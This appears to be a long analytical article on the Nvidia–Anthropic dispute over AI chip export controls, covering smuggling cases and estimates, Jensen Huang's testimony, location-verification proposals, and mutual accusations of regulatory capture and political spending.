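The best-known quarrel of the dispute began on 30 April 2025, when Anthropic published a post asking for a stricter Diffusion Rule. It called smuggling a major threat and wrote that smugglers had hidden processors in "prosthetic baby bumps" and packed GPUs alongside live lobsters. The next day, an Nvidia spokesperson replied that American firms should innovate rather than tell "tall tales" about smuggling "large, heavy, and sensitive electronics" in these ways, and accused Anthropic of trying to manipulate regulators. *Nvidia slams Anthropic for telling ‘tall tales’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Anthropic stood by its submission and called the smuggling problem "well-documented".

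Both examples come from real customs cases. Neither involved a data-centre AI chip, and the smugglers were probably avoiding tax rather than export controls.

### The baby bump and the lobsters

In late 2022, Chinese customs officers in Zhuhai stopped a woman returning from Macau who said she was five months pregnant. Her belly looked too big for that, and she was walking too easily. The officers found 202 Intel processors and nine iPhones under a silicone belly. Liu judged from a photograph in *Smuggler Hid Over 200 Alder Lake CPUs in Fake Silicone Belly* that the processors were Alder Lake chips, which are general-purpose processors that people buy for desktop and gaming PCs. A footnote in Anthropic's comment to the government cites an article whose headline names the Intel chips.

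Hong Kong Customs (2023) announced the other case on 29 April 2023. The day before, officers at the bridge to Zhuhai and Macau had stopped a private car whose occupants had declared it empty. They found about 280 kilograms of live lobsters and 70 graphics cards in the boot, worth about HK$600,000 ($76,500) in total, and arrested the driver and a passenger.

These cards contained Nvidia chips. Tom's Hardware's *Smugglers Hid 70 Graphics Cards Among 617 Pounds of Live Lobster* identified them as probably Quadro K2200s, entry-level cards from 2014 with 4 gigabytes of memory each. Together, the 70 cards had as much memory as three and a half H100s. PC Gamer's *Two men are facing jail time after trying to smuggle GPUs* put their price at about $160 each, or roughly $11,000 in all, which was probably less than the lobsters were worth. Tom's Hardware says so many people smuggle electronics along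 this route because Hong Kong has no sales tax, while the mainland's is as high as 13%.

Anthropic was therefore wrong to present the two cases as ways of evading export controls. Nvidia's reply was also misleading. Nvidia implied that someone had made the stories up and described a server rack, when Anthropic had written about processors and GPUs. The cases show that people hide small electronics to get them into mainland China, which nobody disputed, but they don't show how a buyer there might obtain thousands of AI chips.

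A third example in Anthropic's comment has the same weakness. It describes a "major smuggling operation" that sent 53,000 banned American chips, worth $12 million, to China through a South Korean company between August 2020 and August 2023. The chips were worth about $226 each, while the comment values an H100 at more than $23,000, so they were not data-centre AI processors. The operation also began more than two years before the first AI chip controls.

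The comment's best example was a case in Singapore, where prosecutors had charged three men with fraud over servers worth $390 million. Anthropic wrote that prosecutors alleged a scheme to supply DeepSeek with Nvidia chips. The Reuters headline on the charges was more cautious and attributed the link with Nvidia to the media. Still, the case involved the kind of goods in dispute, in commercial quantities, and Anthropic could have made its point without the lobster example.

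### Estimates of the number of chips

Six weeks after the exchange, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). CNAS estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of about 140,000. It also estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1% and 40% of the training capacity China acquired that year, with a median of 10%. The median for inference capacity was 6%.

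Nobody had counted the smuggled chips, so the researchers estimated the number with a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain quantity, calculates a total, and repeats this thousands of times to get a spread of possible totals. They modelled two kinds of smuggling. In one, shell companies buy fairly small batches from resellers and send them on. In the other, front companies pose as cloud providers, buy in bulk and re-export part of what they receive. Where they could, the researchers based the inputs on cases that journalists had reported.

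CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, with an implied stock of about 100,000 H100s. It calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers have an incentive to exaggerate their stock, and several may advertise the same batch.

Chinese developers' reliance on foreign chips does not imply smuggling. Of 22 notable Chinese models whose hardware was known, developers had trained only two on Chinese chips, but Nvidia could legally sell several capable chips to China until October 2023, and the H20 after that.

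Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) gives a newer estimate, with a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled by the end of 2025 and a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (An H100-equivalent is the 8-bit computing speed of one H100, so a newer chip counts as more than one.) The median would be about a third of China's AI computing power. Epoch reached its figure by estimating both how many chips left legitimate supply chains and how many changed hands on the Chinese grey market.

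The first calculation can be simplified to

chips smuggled = A × r ÷ d

where A is the number of chips in public allegations, r is the share of those that really reached China, and d is the share of all smuggling that has come to light. The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. If half of them reached China and a quarter of smuggling has come to light, the total is about 564,000, close to Epoch's own median of 530,000 for this method. If only 10% has come to light, the total rises to 1.4 million, and if 80% has, it falls to about 176,000.

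The weakest number in this calculation is d. Epoch based its middle value of about 25% partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud, reasoning that investigators who catch a repeat offender can usually trace earlier deals. The guess is sensible, but nobody has measured d for chips.

The grey-market method multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024, Epoch followed CNAS in assuming 38 to 150 sellers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips. Middle values of about 75 sellers and 1,600 chips per seller give a total of roughly 120,000 chips. The extremes give totals of fewer than 8,000 and as many as 1.8 million, which explains why the published ranges are so wide.

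Epoch compared its figures with those of CNAS and of Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at ChinaTalk:

| Estimate | Period | Median number of chips | 90% range | Median in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 17,000 to 772,000 | 103,000 |
| ChinaTalk | To the end of 2025 | 378,000 | 191,000 to 1.01 million | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000 to 1.09 million | 663,000 |

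The agreement between these estimates is less reassuring than it seems because they are not independent. Zakaria started from the CNAS figure, Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS model, and all three relied on many of the same press reports. An error in those reports would affect every estimate in the table.

By these estimates, Amodei was roughly right in January 2025 that a million chips would be hard to smuggle, since that is near the top of Epoch's range for two full years. But the median is almost half a million, far more than minor evasion of a working policy. Smuggling on that scale is also a problem for Nvidia's case against controls. In May 2025, Huang called the controls a failure but also maintained that nobody was diverting chips. If he was right about diversion, the controls were working as intended, at least for the fastest chips.

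### Charges, pleas and press reports

Journalists found the grey market before prosecutors did. According to Epoch AI, in the summer of 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* counted more than 70 distributors advertising restricted chips and contacted 25 of them, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops that claimed to sell the chips. Most deals were small, with one seller describing orders of 200 or 300 chips at a time. Some were larger, including a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s that CNAS cites from *The Information*.

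The *Financial Times* reported in July 2025 that more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips had entered China in about three months, while the H20 was restricted. The most popular was the B200, from Nvidia's newest generation, and one reseller had handled about $400 million. The report was based on contracts and photographs of stock in China, which are stronger evidence than an online listing. The timing suggests that cutting off a legal chip increased demand for illegal ones, though many buyers might have wanted the B200 anyway because it was much faster than the H20.

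The largest criminal case came in March 2026, when American prosecutors charged three men, including an executive of Supermicro, which builds servers around Nvidia's chips. According to Epoch AI, the indictment accuses them of sending $2.5 billion worth of servers to a front company that passed them on to China. It alleges that "most" of the servers went to China and specifies $510 million worth that arrived in April and May 2025, in the same weeks that Nvidia was mocking Anthropic.

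The table lists the main cases in Epoch's count with their legal standing when it published in April 2026.

| Case | Chips | Value | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro employees | About 80,000 | $2.5 billion | US indictment |
| Megaspeed | 50,000 unaccounted for | About $1.7 billion | Press investigation and official inquiry |
| Singapore fraud case | About 15,600 H100s | $390 million | Charges in Singapore |
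| Hao Global | 1,776 H100s | – | US plea deal |
| ALX Solutions | About 1,600 | – | US charges |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100s | – | US charges |

(Epoch lists the Singapore case as two entries, of $140 million and $250 million, which together match the prosecutors' total.)

Hao Global's 1,776 chips, just over 1% of the roughly 157,000 in Epoch's count, are the only ones backed by an admission of guilt. The case was part of Operation Gatekeeper, which the Justice Department announced in December 2025. The department said that the company and its owner had exported, or tried to export, at least $160 million in H100s and H200s. According to a letter Senator Cotton's office released in March 2026, the wider ring bought chips through people who concealed the real customer. The letter also describes a network of four men who sent chips through Malaysia and Thailand, whose alleged leader was about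 to become chief technology officer of a cloud company when police arrested him.

An indictment is better evidence than a newspaper report, because prosecutors have seized documents and must expect to defend their account in court, but a jury may still reject it. The count also depends heavily on two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, which make up about 252,000 of the 282,000 alleged H100-equivalents. If either case failed, the total would fall by 40% to 50%, and Epoch's median would also fall.

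Smugglers have almost certainly brought thousands of restricted chips into China, and there is good evidence for tens of thousands. The estimate of several hundred thousand rests on unproven allegations and an assumption about how much smuggling goes undetected. It may well be right, but courts have confirmed very little of it.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud provider in Singapore, began business in 2023 and quickly became a large buyer of Nvidia's chips. In a letter to the commerce secretary, Senator Tom Cotton called it a spin-off of 7Road, which he described as a cloud company owned by the Chinese government (Senator Cotton's office, 2025). He asked who was helping China obtain American chips through shell companies and subsidiaries.

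The main evidence of smuggling is a gap of about 50,000 between the number of Nvidia GPUs that Megaspeed reportedly imported and the number Nvidia found at its sites. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 of the GPUs by November 2025, as part of hardware worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia inspected Megaspeed's sites, it catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs.

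The missing chips were not necessarily smuggled. Some might have been in storage, in transit or at sites the inspectors did not visit, or Megaspeed might have sold them legally to someone else. Epoch AI accounts for this by letting the number of diverted chips in its model range from zero upwards. Renting chips in Malaysia to Chinese customers was also generally legal at the time, so the presence of such customers would not have shown that any chips had crossed a border.

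Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, after visiting its data centres, because Megaspeed "did not want us to look at some of the boxes", according to Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*. Nvidia's general counsel then put Megaspeed on a list of customers that Nvidia would not supply. A customer with its full stock on site would normally have little reason to stop its supplier from looking inside a box, though Megaspeed might have wanted to hide something else, such as equipment from a competitor.

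Both companies deny wrongdoing, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Huang said in his written statement that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, that recent media reports had raised more questions, and that Nvidia would continue to investigate and cooperate with any government inquiry.

Congress was also asking about Huang's relationship with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence officials reportedly suspect of links to Chinese intelligence. The relationship matters to the case because it might have helped Megaspeed get chips, or information about Nvidia's checks, that another customer would not have got. Huang testified that he never gave her confidential information and did not believe she was a Chinese agent, and Beijing called the spying allegation baseless.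 None of this shows where the 50,000 GPUs are. The same newspaper has also reported that companies in China linked to Alice Huang had restricted Nvidia chips. If investigators confirm this, it would be much more direct evidence of diversion.

### From "no evidence" to sworn testimony

On 17 May 2025, two weeks after the quarrel with Anthropic, Huang told Bloomberg in Taipei that "there's no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Droulers (2025), in *Nvidia CEO sees no evidence of AI chip diversion into China*, reports that he gave two reasons. He said that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tons and would not fit in a pocket or a backpack, and that customers monitored themselves carefully because they wanted to keep buying from Nvidia.

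Huang's argument about size rebuts the baby bump story but not the serious allegations, in which companies order servers and ship them as freight. A lorry can easily carry the two-ton, 72-GPU system he described, and Nvidia's partners also sell Blackwell chips in much smaller servers. His second reason depends on the customer being honest. A front company set up to divert chips loses little if Nvidia later refuses to supply it.

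Huang's claim of "no evidence" was also too strong when he made it. Singapore had charged three men in February, and American newspapers had been interviewing sellers for almost a year. He could have said that Nvidia had no proof, or that its own checks had found nothing. After the Supermicro charges, Senators Jim Banks and Elizabeth Warren quoted his remarks in a letter to the commerce secretary, which the Senate Banking Committee published. They asked the government to halt exports of Nvidia's chips and servers to China and to countries in South-East Asia, according to Tom's Hardware's *US Senators call for a halt to Nvidia GPU exports*.

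Huang changed his account on 1 December 2026, when members of the House questioned him under oath behind closed doors for nearly twelve hours. Deccan Chronicle's *Jensen Huang Says Nvidia Chips Were Diverted to China, Reversing Denials* (2026) quoted Gregory Meeks, who was present, as saying afterwards that Huang "now agrees that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China". CBS News' *Huang's testimony contrasts with past remarks on China and chips* (2026) reported that Huang answered for much of the session that he did not know or did not recall.

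Two days later, Huang made the admission in public and again under oath. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. He blamed a complicated supply chain, in which Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, who sell finished machines to data centres and cloud providers. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang finally admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) linked the admission directly to the quarrel of May 2025.

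Huang's admission was narrower than some of the headlines. He accepted that smuggling happens but did not concede that Nvidia knew about it when it made the sales. He told the senators he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought was diverting them or would do so. Mollman reports that when Warren accused him of misleading investors and the public, Huang answered, "It was not a lie," and repeated that he believed Megaspeed had not diverted chips. Warren also asked whether Nvidia's export licence applications had accurately described the risk of Chinese military use. Huang said the company had argued that China's military was unlikely to depend on American technology.

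Whether Huang's 2025 statement was honest depends partly on when Nvidia's inspectors found the unopened boxes. Nvidia cut Megaspeed off in June, within about six weeks of the interview in Taipei. If the inspectors had found the boxes by 17 May and told Huang, he knew of at least one suspicious customer when he said there was no evidence. If they visited later, he was careless about public reports, but his statement was consistent with what his company had found. Scott demanded that Nvidia preserve its records, which should show the order of events.

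Huang offered no estimate in the testimony of how many chips smugglers had taken. Anthropic was right that AI chip smuggling was a real problem in 2025, and Nvidia was wrong to dispute it, even though Anthropic had chosen some of the worst available examples.

### Location checks and "kill switches"

Officials who suspect diversion usually have to send someone to look for the chips. CNAS recommended software that would let owners prove remotely that their chips were not in China, and suggested that BIS make periodic proof a condition of export licences.

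One method is to time a signal. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, and the chip answers with a coded reply that only it can produce. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond and have to go both ways, so

distance from the server in kilometres ≤ 100 × t

where t is the time between challenge and reply in milliseconds. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,000 kilometres away, and no part of mainland China is that close to Singapore.

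A fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because network congestion can also delay replies. A chip without power or an internet connection doesn't reply at all, so the software could not have located any chips in Megaspeed's unopened boxes. But it could have quickly shown how many of the 136,000 GPUs were running in Malaysia and given inspectors a list of the rest.

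Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory. The bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on advanced chips before export. Sellers would have to tell BIS if they learned that someone had diverted or tampered with a chip. The bill would also require officials to study further mechanisms.

Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, published the company's objection on 5 August 2025, five days after China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over supposed backdoors in the H20. Reber wrote that Nvidia's chips had no backdoors or "kill switches" (hidden controls that could disable a chip remotely) and should never have them. He argued that a hidden control is a weakness that criminals or hostile governments could find and use, in hospitals and power systems as well as in data centres. He cited the Clipper chip as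 a precedent. It was a 1990s American encryption device with built-in government access, and researchers found serious flaws in it.

This is a strong argument against kill switches. Security engineers have made it about encryption for decades, and a hardware flaw in millions of chips would be very hard to repair. The argument is much weaker against a location check, which reveals where a chip is but cannot turn it off. Reber accepted features like finding a lost phone because the owner chooses to use them, and the CNAS proposal is similar. Nvidia had better reason to worry about the bill's further mechanisms, which Congress had not defined.

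Nvidia also had a commercial reason to object. Talk of tracking had already given Beijing an argument against the H20, whether or not Chinese officials believed it. But a feature that deters Chinese buyers would not reduce sales of chips that Nvidia is already barred from selling to China, and the smuggling cases involved those chips.

By December 2026, Nvidia had developed and deployed its own tool to detect and prevent smuggling, Huang told the Senate. The tool, Fleet Intelligence, helps to identify where the company's chips are. Nvidia had therefore accepted the purpose of the checks it resisted in 2025, and shown that at least some form of them was practical. But if customers can decline to run the tool, the operators who install it will be the honest ones. If the law required it, officials could treat a chip's failure to report as a reason for an inspection.

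Nvidia also created the posts of chief compliance officer and vice president of global intelligence, and its board set up a committee on national security and export controls. These changes may help, but the company is still policing customers it profits from.

Other proposals focus on how chips are sold and shipped. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* recommends that the government certify distributors, require approved shipping companies and replace paper waybills with digital ones that are harder to forge. These measures would make it harder to use an unknown reseller, but they would do less against the largest schemes that prosecutors and journalists have described, in which the suspects worked for an established server maker or the buyer was a cloud company with real data centres.

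More inspectors would help against both. In 2025 BIS had a budget of $191 million, of which about $55 million went to enforcement. According to CNAS, smugglers probably made about $140 million in profit from three reported deals. The White House had asked Congress to raise BIS's budget to $313 million. Anthropic, Google and CNAS all wanted more funding for BIS, and the industry objected to this remedy less than to any other.

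### Subsidiaries abroad and rented chips

A Chinese company can also use restricted chips without bringing them into China, by buying them through a foreign subsidiary or renting them in someone else's data centre. According to Hendrix, Scott complained at the hearing that Chinese developers were remotely using American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. He mentioned this alongside smuggling, but the law had treated the two very differently.

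BIS dealt with subsidiaries first, and its May 2026 guidance affects what investigators have to prove. If a buyer in Malaysia has a Chinese parent company, an unlicensed sale breaks the rules even when every chip stays in Malaysia. Megaspeed's ownership could therefore matter as much as the location of its GPUs. Cotton described Megaspeed as a spin-off, which indicates its origin but does not prove who controlled it when Nvidia made the sales.

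Renting chips remotely was generally legal until the remote-access rule of November 2026, and the smuggling estimates don't include it. The new licence requirement depends on what the exporter knows about a data centre's customers, so a cloud provider can still get around it by hiding who they are.

Closing the legal route may also make smuggling more attractive. A developer that could rent B200s in Malaysia had little reason to pay a smuggler's premium and risk losing the shipment. After November 2026 it had fewer alternatives, and Nvidia had also stopped selling the H200 to China. Asking prices for H200 servers in mainland China had already risen steeply, so smugglers who could still get chips could earn more from each one.

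Location checks cannot enforce the new rule, since a rented chip stays where its owner reported it. Officials need to know who is renting the chips, and they depend largely on cloud providers for that information. Nvidia's new verification requirement likewise makes neoclouds responsible for the first check on their own customers.

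## Accusations of regulatory capture and commercial self-interest

Nvidia and Anthropic each had a commercial reason to want the policy it recommended, and from May 2025 their dispute over chip exports was also about motives. Nvidia and Trump administration officials accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, which means bending regulation to serve a private interest. Senators later accused Nvidia of putting its sales ahead of national security.

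### Why companies ask for regulation

The economist George Stigler set out the modern theory of regulatory capture in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971). He argued that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them, and that it works "primarily for" their benefit. If a rule costs 100 million people $5 each and passes the money to five companies, each gains $100 million and can afford lobbyists, while hardly anyone will campaign to save $5.

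Stigler noted that an industry may ask the government to keep out newcomers. He pointed out that the US airline regulator had not let any new major carrier start since 1938. An industry may also want the government to act against substitutes for its product and support products that are used with it. His example was butter producers, who want the government to suppress margarine and encourage bread.

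Anthropic's models compete with Chinese models, and Nvidia's chips compete with Huawei's. Chips and models are complements, so each company profits when the other's product is cheap and plentiful.

In 1983 Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked at the Federal Trade Commission, explained why rules that serve private interests often have sincere supporters. In parts of the American South, the law banned alcohol sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, which gave politicians a respectable reason for it. Bootleggers liked the ban because it closed their legal competitors for a day, and they profited from it without ever having to meet the Baptists.

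Yandle's story doesn't settle whether the ban was wise, but it is a reason to look at the details of a rule. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), by Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, does this for an American law that both environmentalists and producers of high-sulphur coal had supported. The law pushed new power stations to install expensive scrubbers even if they burned clean coal, which helped the producers more than it improved air quality.

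Sleepy (2026), in *英伟达听证会背后，Anthropic派系的五年围猎* ("Behind the Nvidia Hearing, the Anthropic Faction's Five-Year Hunt"), retells Yandle's story of Baptists and bootleggers and concludes that Anthropic is both. The article is hostile to the company, but the idea is useful. If a company's beliefs and profits both favor a policy, its support for that policy cannot show which matters more to it, so conduct that costs it money is more informative.

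### The quarrel over motive

Huang and Amodei were on bad terms long before they argued about exports. *Anthropic CEO called Jensen Huang 'kind of Trump-like' during heated dinner* (Freedman, 2026) describes a book excerpt by the journalist Kevin Roose about a 2022 dinner. Nvidia and Anthropic clashed over a comparison between Nvidia's chips and Google's, and Huang reportedly called an Anthropic executive a "bean counter".

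Nvidia first publicly questioned Anthropic's motives in May 2025, in the statement that dismissed its smuggling examples as "tall tales". In *NVIDIA and Anthropic Clash Over AI Chip Export Controls*, McKay quotes the spokesperson as saying, "America cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI." Both companies were trying to influence the government, and Nvidia had attacked the same rule in January. Lobbying amounts to regulatory capture only if the policy serves the company at the public's expense.

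In Paris that June, Huang said he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said (Nolan, 2025, *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says he disagrees with almost everything Anthropic CEO Dario*). Amodei had recently warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Huang claimed that Amodei thought AI was so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, and so expensive that nobody else should (Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic fires back at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*). Anthropic replied that Amodei had never said this and had proposed a national transparency standard that would apply to Anthropic too.

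On a podcast on 30 July, Amodei called the claim that he wanted to control the industry "the most outrageous lie I've ever heard", according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. He said that his father had died in 2006 of an illness that became far more curable a few years later, and that this was why he wanted AI to advance medicine quickly. Nvidia now used the term "regulatory capture" itself, saying that lobbying for it "against open source" would make AI less safe and less democratic.

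Amodei has the better case on the narrow point of disclosure, because a duty to publish safety information does not stop anyone else from building AI. Nvidia's complaint about open source is harder to dismiss, because Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with developers who give theirs away. Amodei called open source a "red herring", arguing that nobody can read a language model's weights as they could read ordinary source code. He is right about the weights, but users can still download and run an open model without paying Anthropic.

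David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, took up the accusation in October 2025 in response to an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, about why people should be both hopeful about AI and afraid of it. Sacks accused the company of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering" and said this was harming start-ups (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). According to 404 Media, he later said the real problem was Anthropic's plan to bring in "Woke AI and other AI regulations" through Democratic states such as California.

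Clark replied on X that working with start-ups had changed Anthropic's views on regulation and made it favour a federal standard, and he offered to work with Sacks on one. Amodei published a longer statement on 21 October. He said that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers, and he praised Vice President JD Vance's recent comments on AI. He also wrote that the real danger to American leadership was American chips filling Chinese data centres.

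The law at issue was California's SB 53, which Anthropic was the only major AI developer to support. It requires companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish their safety protocols. Because its main burden falls on companies of Anthropic's size and larger, it is a poor way to keep out newcomers. It could still give Anthropic a small advantage over other large developers, which might have had to change more because Anthropic had already published such a protocol. Export controls fit Stigler's theory better because they directly hold back foreign competitors, but Sacks's charge concerned domestic regulation.

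People commenting on the dispute had financial interests too. Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", disclosed that the investment firm where he is a partner owns part of the company. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks had kept hundreds of investments in companies with ties to AI while advising on AI policy. Sacks denied any conflict of interest.

The argument returned in August 2026, when Amodei wrote a long defence of Anthropic's approach to regulation after an investor criticised the company on a podcast that Sacks co-hosts (Fortune, 2026). At a White House lunch on 29 September, Huang, who had said he wanted no new AI laws, and other executives questioned Amodei about his public warnings. Amodei said it was important to be honest, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *Jensen Huang questioned Dario Amodei's AI warnings at the White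 House* (Stan, 2026).

### What each company gained and gave up

Anthropic gains from export controls mainly because they slow Chinese developers, whose free models compete with its paid ones. In *Nvidia's shocking U-turn is bad news for Anthropic*, Olson (2026) writes that Amodei must persuade customers that Claude is good enough to justify a much higher price. But several investors told Olson that stronger Chinese models would mostly lower prices for mid-level AI, and that Anthropic would keep its most valuable customers. If they are right, the company gains less from controls than its critics assume.

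Anthropic's use of Amazon's and Google's chips has also drawn suspicion. Sleepy reports that Amazon built it a cluster with more than a million Trainium2 chips, that Google agreed to supply up to a million TPUs, and that in August 2026 Anthropic announced plans to help design its own chip. Amazon and Google both own shares in Anthropic and compete with Nvidia. But a ban on exports to China does little to help them compete, because Nvidia can use the same manufacturing capacity to make chips for American customers, including OpenAI. Anthropic can more safely quarrel with Nvidia because it has other suppliers, so its willingness to do so is weaker evidence of conviction.

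Anthropic accepted its clearest cost in September 2025, when it banned customers with majority Chinese ownership, wherever they were based, though no law required it to. An executive told the Financial Times that the ban would reduce revenue by the low hundreds of millions of dollars. That would be a few per cent of Anthropic's sales, which were then running at about $5 billion a year.

Anthropic's ban on sales to Chinese-owned companies also had commercial advantages. Chinese developers could use Claude's answers to train competing models, and in February 2026 Anthropic published a report accusing several of doing so. Anthropic was also asking Washington to restrict Nvidia's sales to China, and would have looked hypocritical if it had kept selling to Chinese-owned companies itself. The ban counts against the view that Anthropic cares only about short-term revenue, but a company planning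 for long-term profit might have done the same.

Better evidence predates Anthropic's first product. Sleepy, citing Roose's book, reports that in 2021 Amodei and Clark wrote a memo recommending limits on exports of Nvidia's GPUs to China and gave it to Ben Buchanan, who worked in the White House. Anthropic was a new company that year and did not release Claude until 2023. Its founders may have foreseen Chinese competition, but they had no sales to protect and no large contracts with Amazon or Google. Sleepy presents the memo as the beginning of a campaign against Nvidia, but the memo also suggests that the founders supported export limits before they had much money at stake.

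The same article shows that Anthropic's allies are not fully independent of it. Richard Fontaine, who runs CNAS, became a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust in June 2025, the month CNAS published its smuggling estimate. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, finances a foundation that has supported the Institute for Progress (IFP), the think tank that made the case against the H20. These connections do not make the research wrong, and people who already agreed about chips had reason to work together. But agreement among Anthropic, CNAS and IFP is weaker evidence for a policy than agreement among three unconnected groups would be.

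Nvidia had more immediate revenue at stake. It did not choose to lose its H20 orders, so the loss explains its objection but does not show that it made a sacrifice for American leadership. Supporting a policy that strengthened the United States but reduced Nvidia's sales would have been a sacrifice, but in 2025 Nvidia opposed the main proposals of that kind, including priority for American buyers and compulsory location checks. It stopped supplying Megaspeed that June, but continuing to sell to a customer it suspected would have exposed it to legal trouble.

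Nvidia's support for open models also fits its commercial interests. Olson notes that Nvidia could sell far more chips if many of Anthropic's competitors thrived. According to Sleepy, Nvidia is spending $26 billion over five years on its own open models, and in September 2026 it announced a $12.93 billion purchase of Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them.

Huang may still believe what he says about American leadership. He kept making the argument to senators in December 2026, after Nvidia had stopped selling AI chips to China and when repeating it could only irritate them. This is only modest evidence of his sincerity, since Nvidia could hope to sell there again. Nearly everything the company did in 2025 is what one would expect from a business protecting its revenue.

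Microsoft and Amazon stood to gain priority for chips and easier expansion abroad from the GAIN AI Act. Supporting it risked annoying Nvidia and the White House, although Amazon limited that risk by giving its support privately. Microsoft had lobbied against the AI Diffusion Rule but then supported this bill, which restricted Nvidia's sales to China while loosening the rules for Microsoft's own data centres. Commercial interest explains both positions, whereas a general belief in tighter or looser export controls explains only one. Neither company is known to have given up anything comparable to the Chinese-owned customers that Anthropic gave up.

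### Nvidia's investment in Anthropic

On 18 November 2025, five days after the Wall Street Journal reported Amazon's support for the GAIN AI Act, Nvidia committed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and Microsoft up to $5 billion. Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity from Microsoft's cloud. It planned to use up to a gigawatt of Nvidia's newest systems, according to Sleepy.

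Part of Nvidia's money could therefore return as chip sales. The investment also gave Nvidia a larger role at Anthropic, a leading developer that relied heavily on competitors' chips, and a share of any profits Anthropic gained from controls on China. Nvidia made similar investments elsewhere, including $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026, so the Anthropic deal was part of a wider strategy of financing its customers.

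Neither side changed its position on China. Two weeks after the announcement, Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra asked senators to block sales of H200-class chips, while Huang continued to seek permission to sell them. Amodei condemned the H200 decision at Davos in January 2026. If Nvidia had hoped the deal would silence Anthropic, it did not. Anthropic was criticising a company that had promised it up to $10 billion, which is hard to explain by short-term profit. But the risk to Anthropic was limited because Nvidia also wanted the chip sales that came with the deal.

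Huang softened his public position in December 2026, when Congress was questioning him about smuggling and the scandal that had led to his resignation. Those pressures are a much more likely cause of the change than an investment made a year earlier.

### Political spending

Federal disclosures show that Nvidia and Anthropic each spent less than $1 million on lobbying in 2024 and several million in 2025. Companies report quarterly totals and list the bills they discussed, but not how much they spent on each, so the figures do not show which company spent more on lobbying about chip exports. Anthropic declined to comment publicly on the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026, although its disclosure for that quarter listed the bill, according to Sleepy.

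Both companies also gave much larger sums outside formal lobbying:

| Giver | Recipient | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | President Trump's White House ballroom | $25 million |
| Anthropic | Public First's non-profit arm | $40 million, in two gifts |
| Dario Amodei | Public First's political action committee | $1 million |

Huang confirmed to the Senate Banking Committee that Nvidia had donated to the ballroom. The Straits Times reported that the company made the donation a couple of months before the administration allowed H200 sales to China. Trump also holds millions of dollars in Nvidia shares. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments and denies any conflict of interest.

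Public First supports candidates who favour AI regulation and export controls. One of its founders is Brad Carson, whose advocacy group campaigned for the GAIN AI Act. Sleepy reports that Anthropic made its first gift to Public First, of $20 million, on 12 February 2026, two days after Amodei met Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee and, separately, Elizabeth Warren. Warren announced the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act at about the same time. But a House committee had already approved the House version by 42 votes to 2, and Warren had co-sponsored the GAIN AI Act months earlier, so she did not need a donation to persuade her to support export controls.

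A group linked to Public First also spent more than $260,000 supporting the re-election of Senator Pete Ricketts. Ricketts had chaired the hearing where Chhabra testified, and he then introduced the SAFE Chips Act before Anthropic's first gift. The spending therefore cannot have caused the bill, though it could have rewarded him or helped to keep a useful ally in office.

A company interested only in profit would make such a gift if

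p × V > L

where L is the cost of the gift, V is what the policy is worth to the company, and p is how much the gift raises the chance of getting it. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in its best quarter, and the government's 25% share would have left it $1.8 billion. If half of that was profit, a $25 million donation paid for itself by raising the chance of approval by about three percentage points. For Anthropic's $40 million to pay at the same odds, the policies Public First supports would have to be worth about $1.4 billion to it. Olson puts the company's value at more than a trillion dollars, so that is plausible. A profit-seeking company could have made either gift, and so could a sincere one.

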